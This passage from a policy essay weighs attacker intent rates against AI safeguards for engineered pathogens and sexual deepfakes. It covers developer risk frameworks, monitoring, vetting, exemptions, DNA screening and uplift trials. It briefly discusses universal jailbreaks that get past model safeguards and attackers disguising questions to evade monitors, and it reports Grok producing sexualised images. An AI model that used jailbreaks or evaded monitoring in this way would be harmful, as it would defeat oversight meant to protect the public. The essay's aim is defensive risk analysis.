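The dispute over the number of capable Americans supports this reply. If the two specialists had only called the number "large" and "small", they might have argued indefinitely. Because they gave figures, we can see that they differ mainly about one laboratory stage and about unsupervised access, and researchers could investigate both. The intent rate is harder to estimate, because no experiment can measure it and confidential police files may be the only source of better data.

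The critics have a stronger case when someone compares a single estimate with a fixed threshold. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year in the AI scenario at about $100 billion and concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. With the same AI abilities but the appendix's intent rate of one in a billion, the scenario adds only about 500 deaths a year, valued at less than $5 billion.

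## What should developers and governments do differently?

Developers and governments can use the evidence about attackers without relying on any one estimate of how many there are. For each harm, they can ask how many people already want to cause it, what stops them now, what simpler option they have, whether AI removes the obstacle that stops them, and how bad one success would be. The table shows the answers for two very different harms.

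| Question | Sexual deepfakes | An engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| How many people want to cause it? | Many | Very few: by Righetti's estimate, about one science graduate in 30 million makes a serious attempt each year |
| What stops them now? | Very little, since an app needs one photograph and a few taps | Lack of skill, time and materials, and the risk of arrest |
| What simpler option do they have? | Hardly any | Guns, knives and bombs, except for someone who wants to kill much of humanity |
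| Does AI remove the obstacle? | It already has | In part: it supplies knowledge, but not practice or materials |
| How bad is one success? | Serious harm to one person | Possibly millions of deaths |

For deepfakes, the total number matters most. If a safeguard had stopped nine in ten of the estimated three million sexualised images that Grok made in 11 days, Grok would still have made about 300,000, but far fewer people would have become victims.

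The share of attempts that a safeguard stops can be a misleading measure of how well it prevents pathogen attacks. By the persistence estimates given earlier, 84% of attackers give up within six months, but a safeguard that discouraged all of them and nobody else would prevent only 13% of successful attacks. Developers should therefore judge deepfake safeguards by how much they reduce casual misuse, and biological safeguards by how well they work against very patient people.

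### What companies assume about attackers

Every safety framework that a leading AI developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). But a framework can cover this risk without estimating how many people would attempt a biological attack.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes attackers by their skill and resources. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make known chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns new weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19, made by a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Neither threshold depends on how many such people would attack.

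Once a model crosses the lower threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". That likelihood depends partly on intent. The wording leaves open whether to measure the risk from each user or from all users combined. Suppose a graduate's yearly chance of causing an epidemic rises from one in ten billion to one in a billion. Each graduate's chance is still negligible, but across 20 million graduates, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.2% to 2%. Developers should therefore make the argument about all their users together.

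Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that individuals and small groups sometimes attempt mass murder, and that known chemical or biological weapons could make such attempts much deadlier. Anthropic considers the expected harm from biological attacks substantial "even if the overall rate of attempts is relatively small", but doesn't estimate that rate. To support the view that AI could make attacks materially more likely, it cites Righetti's analysis, in which the intent rate is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Anthropic says it is unsure about attackers' characteristics and skill, and that it would consider any significant change in the number of potential attackers, but such a change would be hard to notice without an initial estimate.

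Anthropic expects a biological weapon to take months to make, and a non-expert to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for a whole range of forbidden questions. It had predicted that an effective, publicly known one would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. By February, it knew of none in over six months. At one day in ten, someone working for six months could use one on about 18 days.

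But 18 days may be more than an attacker needs. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker might get a detailed plan in a single session and then work alone, though it thinks this is less likely to succeed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), objects that someone stuck on one problem may need only one good answer. This is more likely to be true of someone with partial training than of a novice, so safeguards that interrupt long conversations may be least effective against the more capable attackers.

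For new weapons, Anthropic has started to estimate how likely attackers are to try. According to thezvi, it estimates in its August 2026 risk report that each potential attacker has a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these figures gives a range of one in 200,000 to one in 500 per attacker. The overall range, one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, is ten times higher at both ends, which implies about ten potential attackers.

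Intelligence agencies can check a list of ten well-resourced groups or states, but not a rate for millions of strangers. The list also shows what would change if AI made the work cheaper. With 100 capable groups instead of ten, the same percentages would give a range from one in 2,000 to almost one in five. thezvi thinks the percentages are too low for large countries that expect to succeed, and asks how many attempts each attacker could make.

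OpenAI's definition of severe harm is based on deaths and economic damage, so it covers the last of the five questions but not the number of attackers. Google DeepMind's safety paper goes further by considering what kinds of people might take each route to harm, but not how many. The safety-case model by Clymer and colleagues is the most explicit about attackers, because a developer has to enter how many attempts people will make and how much time they will spend.

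### Matching safeguards to people

Small obstacles deter many casual offenders, so safeguards against deepfakes are best placed in the products those offenders use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes plans to test consumer apps that generate or edit content, because criminal use of these apps is likely to grow as they become more popular. Where making sexual deepfakes is illegal, governments could also tell people so, with adverts like the British ones about booters.

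Monitoring works better against persistent attackers, because a long project gives a developer many chances to notice it. If a monitoring system has a 5% chance of flagging each harmful question, someone who asks one question will probably escape notice, while someone who asks 60 has a 95% chance of being flagged at least once. This calculation assumes that each question is flagged independently, but an attacker who finds a good disguise for one question may be able to use it for all 60.

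Because attackers are so rare, even an accurate monitoring system would mostly flag innocent people. If a service has 100 million users and ten of them are trying to make a biological weapon, a system that flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, would produce nine correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Banning everyone flagged would therefore be unfair. Trained staff could review 10,000 accounts, but police could not investigate them all. Anthropic reported in February that it had put less emphasis on analysing conversations after the event because it had not found the results "actionable enough". That may be a mistake for catching the most persistent attackers. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 users must let the company keep their data for 30 days, but 30 days of records would show only part of a six-month project.

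Developers can also restrict their most dangerous products to people they have vetted. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Under plans from October 2024, Anthropic would decide whether to relax safeguards based on how trustworthy the partner is and how beneficial its work is (Anthropic, 2026). These rules have to keep attackers out, but the company doesn't need to know how many attackers exist to apply them.

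The checks can fail on a large scale. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on the contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that vetted them could not have screened out even attackers seeking known weapons.

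Because motivated attackers are scarce, this mistake was probably much less dangerous than it sounds. At Righetti's rate for science graduates, the chance that any of the 50,000 contractors began a serious attempt in those 11 months is about one in 700. At ten times that rate, the chance is still only about one in 70. But these estimates depend on the contractors being a random group. If attackers had known about the gap, some might have taken the job to exploit it, and the average rate would be a poor guide to the risk.

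Vetting is also weak against a respected professional, such as the government researcher whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters.

#### Controls that don't depend on the chatbot

A persistent attacker who meets good safeguards at one company can try another or use a freely available model. Anthropic no longer promises to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what competitors do, and one reason it gives is that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It argues in its policy that outside bodies should judge the safety arguments of all leading developers, probably under national regulation. Covering all of them matters more for pathogens than for deepfakes, because the people most likely to complete a weapon are also the most likely to look for another model.

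Governments can also support safeguards that work whichever AI model an attacker uses. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check both the customer and the sequence. Anthropic notes that cheaper DNA and standard laboratory kits have made materials less of an obstacle. The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan includes stronger screening of DNA orders. Attackers could still order from a supplier that doesn't check, which is a good reason to make screening compulsory. Screening doesn't address deepfakes, and it is less useful against an insider whose laboratory regularly orders DNA.

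### The cost to legitimate researchers

Safeguards against rare attackers also limit the help that legitimate biologists get from AI. Axios reports that Fable 5 automatically passes certain biology and chemistry questions to a less capable model. thezvi describes the range of biology questions that trigger this as sometimes comically broad. A weaker answer is better than a refusal, but it may be of little use for difficult research.

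How much inconvenience safeguards can justify depends heavily on the intent rate. In Righetti's scenario, AI without safeguards causes about $100 billion in additional harm a year. If safeguards prevented half of that and affected ten million scientists and students, they would be worthwhile at any cost below $5,000 per person per year. At the much lower intent rate in the appendix of Righetti's report, the limit falls below $250. A filter that wasted two hours of a biologist's time each month, at $50 an hour, would cost $1,200 a year, which is worthwhile only at the higher rate. Neither calculation includes deaths caused by slower medical research.

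Exemptions can greatly reduce the burden that filters place on legitimate users. In February, Anthropic allowed one large life-science company up to 10,000 exemptions from its filters, and a few hundred other people had them too. Anthropic also serves models without the filters to users with American security clearances, on isolated government networks. At Righetti's rate for biology PhDs, 10,000 people would make one serious attempt in about 330 years, even if nobody vetted them. Vetting is therefore mainly needed to catch people who seek an exemption to misuse it or who steal someone else's access. Since November 2025, Anthropic has approved individual employees at large organisations instead of exempting everyone, which leaves fewer exempt accounts to steal.

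University researchers and small companies may find it harder to get exemptions than a large drug company does. If one trusted body checked each scientist and several developers accepted the result, they would not have to repeat the process for each developer. But a mistaken approval would be more dangerous, because it would give someone exemptions for several models at once.

### What evaluations should add

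Anthropic gave participants in its weapons-planning trials up to two days to write a plan. In results republished in February, people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The ratio was 2.53, just below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Every plan still contained critical failures. The ratio compares the quality of plans, not the number of people who could carry one out, so using it as a multiplier for risk would be a mistake.

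Anthropic acknowledges that such trials leave out persistence, hands-on skill and access to materials. A longer trial could measure persistence if the organisers let volunteers leave at any time and recorded when they did. Volunteers give up for different reasons from attackers, so the dropout rate alone would mean little. But if volunteers with AI consistently lasted twice as long as those without it, modellers would have their first direct evidence that AI affects persistence.

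Trials also need participants with more varied skills. Including people with partial training would show whether AI lets them catch up with specialists before it lets complete novices do so. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that researchers start piloting designs for measuring uplift to experts now. It suggests running a new randomised trial every six months and argues that the main obstacle is a shortage of talented people, especially for operations, rather than money. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic run more trials with people and work with outsiders on new tests and independent risk assessments.

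Almost no trial tests whether people would choose the harder method. Researchers could study this safely by offering volunteers a choice between an easy task with a small prize and a long, difficult one with a large prize. Half the volunteers would have access to AI. If AI improved performance on both tasks but hardly changed which one people chose, that would support the relative-cost argument. If many more people chose the difficult task, capability tests would be missing part of the risk. The experiment couldn't reproduce an attacker's motives, but it could show how people respond when a difficult project starts to look feasible. The February report recognises that AI's share of the blame for an attack would depend partly on what the attacker would otherwise have done. Developers could try to measure this rather than only mention it.

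#### Records of real attempts

Developers have information about attackers that no trial can provide. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes investigations of misuse in seven areas, and the company shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Case studies help improve safeguards, but estimating an intent rate requires counts. Developers could report how many users made apparently serious attempts to get help with a weapon, how long those users continued, and whether they gave up or asked about something simpler after a refusal. Developers would also have to report the total number of users and their definition of a serious attempt.

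Anthropic notes that governments know more than companies do about attackers' plans and intentions. Police and intelligence agencies could publish yearly totals of serious CBRN plots, including abandoned ones, without naming suspects or describing methods. Even rough totals would help show whether the true number is close to the publicly recorded one or 30 times higher. Matching individual suspects to chatbot accounts would be even more informative, but it would require legal protection for the many innocent people whom monitoring flags.

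### Acting before anyone can measure intent

Better records will take years, and developers release new models every few months. The case for precaution is that waiting for them could be disastrous. Anthropic argues that biological attacks are hard to defend against and might come without warning. It cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a similar pandemic had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $16 billion a year in the United States alone.

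thezvi makes a point about timing that turns scarcity into a reason for caution. Because so few people want to do this, and people often fail to act on what they want, an attack will probably not happen until well after AI has made it possible. Developers who waited for an attempt might then find that freely available models already had the same abilities, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

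One objection to this reasoning is that it can justify almost any restriction. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh a tiny probability, and without a way to measure that probability, nobody can show that a restriction has gone too far. The same argument would have counted against training so many biologists, yet their numbers grew for decades without a wave of attacks. Restrictions may also drive users to unmonitored models. Work on a possible epidemic also takes staff away from deepfakes and fraud, which already have victims. Even within Anthropic, people disagree about how large the biological risk is.

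These objections are much stronger against blocking whole fields of biology than against blocking detailed help with a weapon, which very few people need. They are also weaker when a developer can easily reverse the measure. GovAI advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and to consider which results should lead to their use. Developers should also plan when to relax them. A developer could commit to narrowing its biology filters if trials with people of mixed skill kept finding little uplift, and to tightening them if shared records showed refused users returning to the subject for months.
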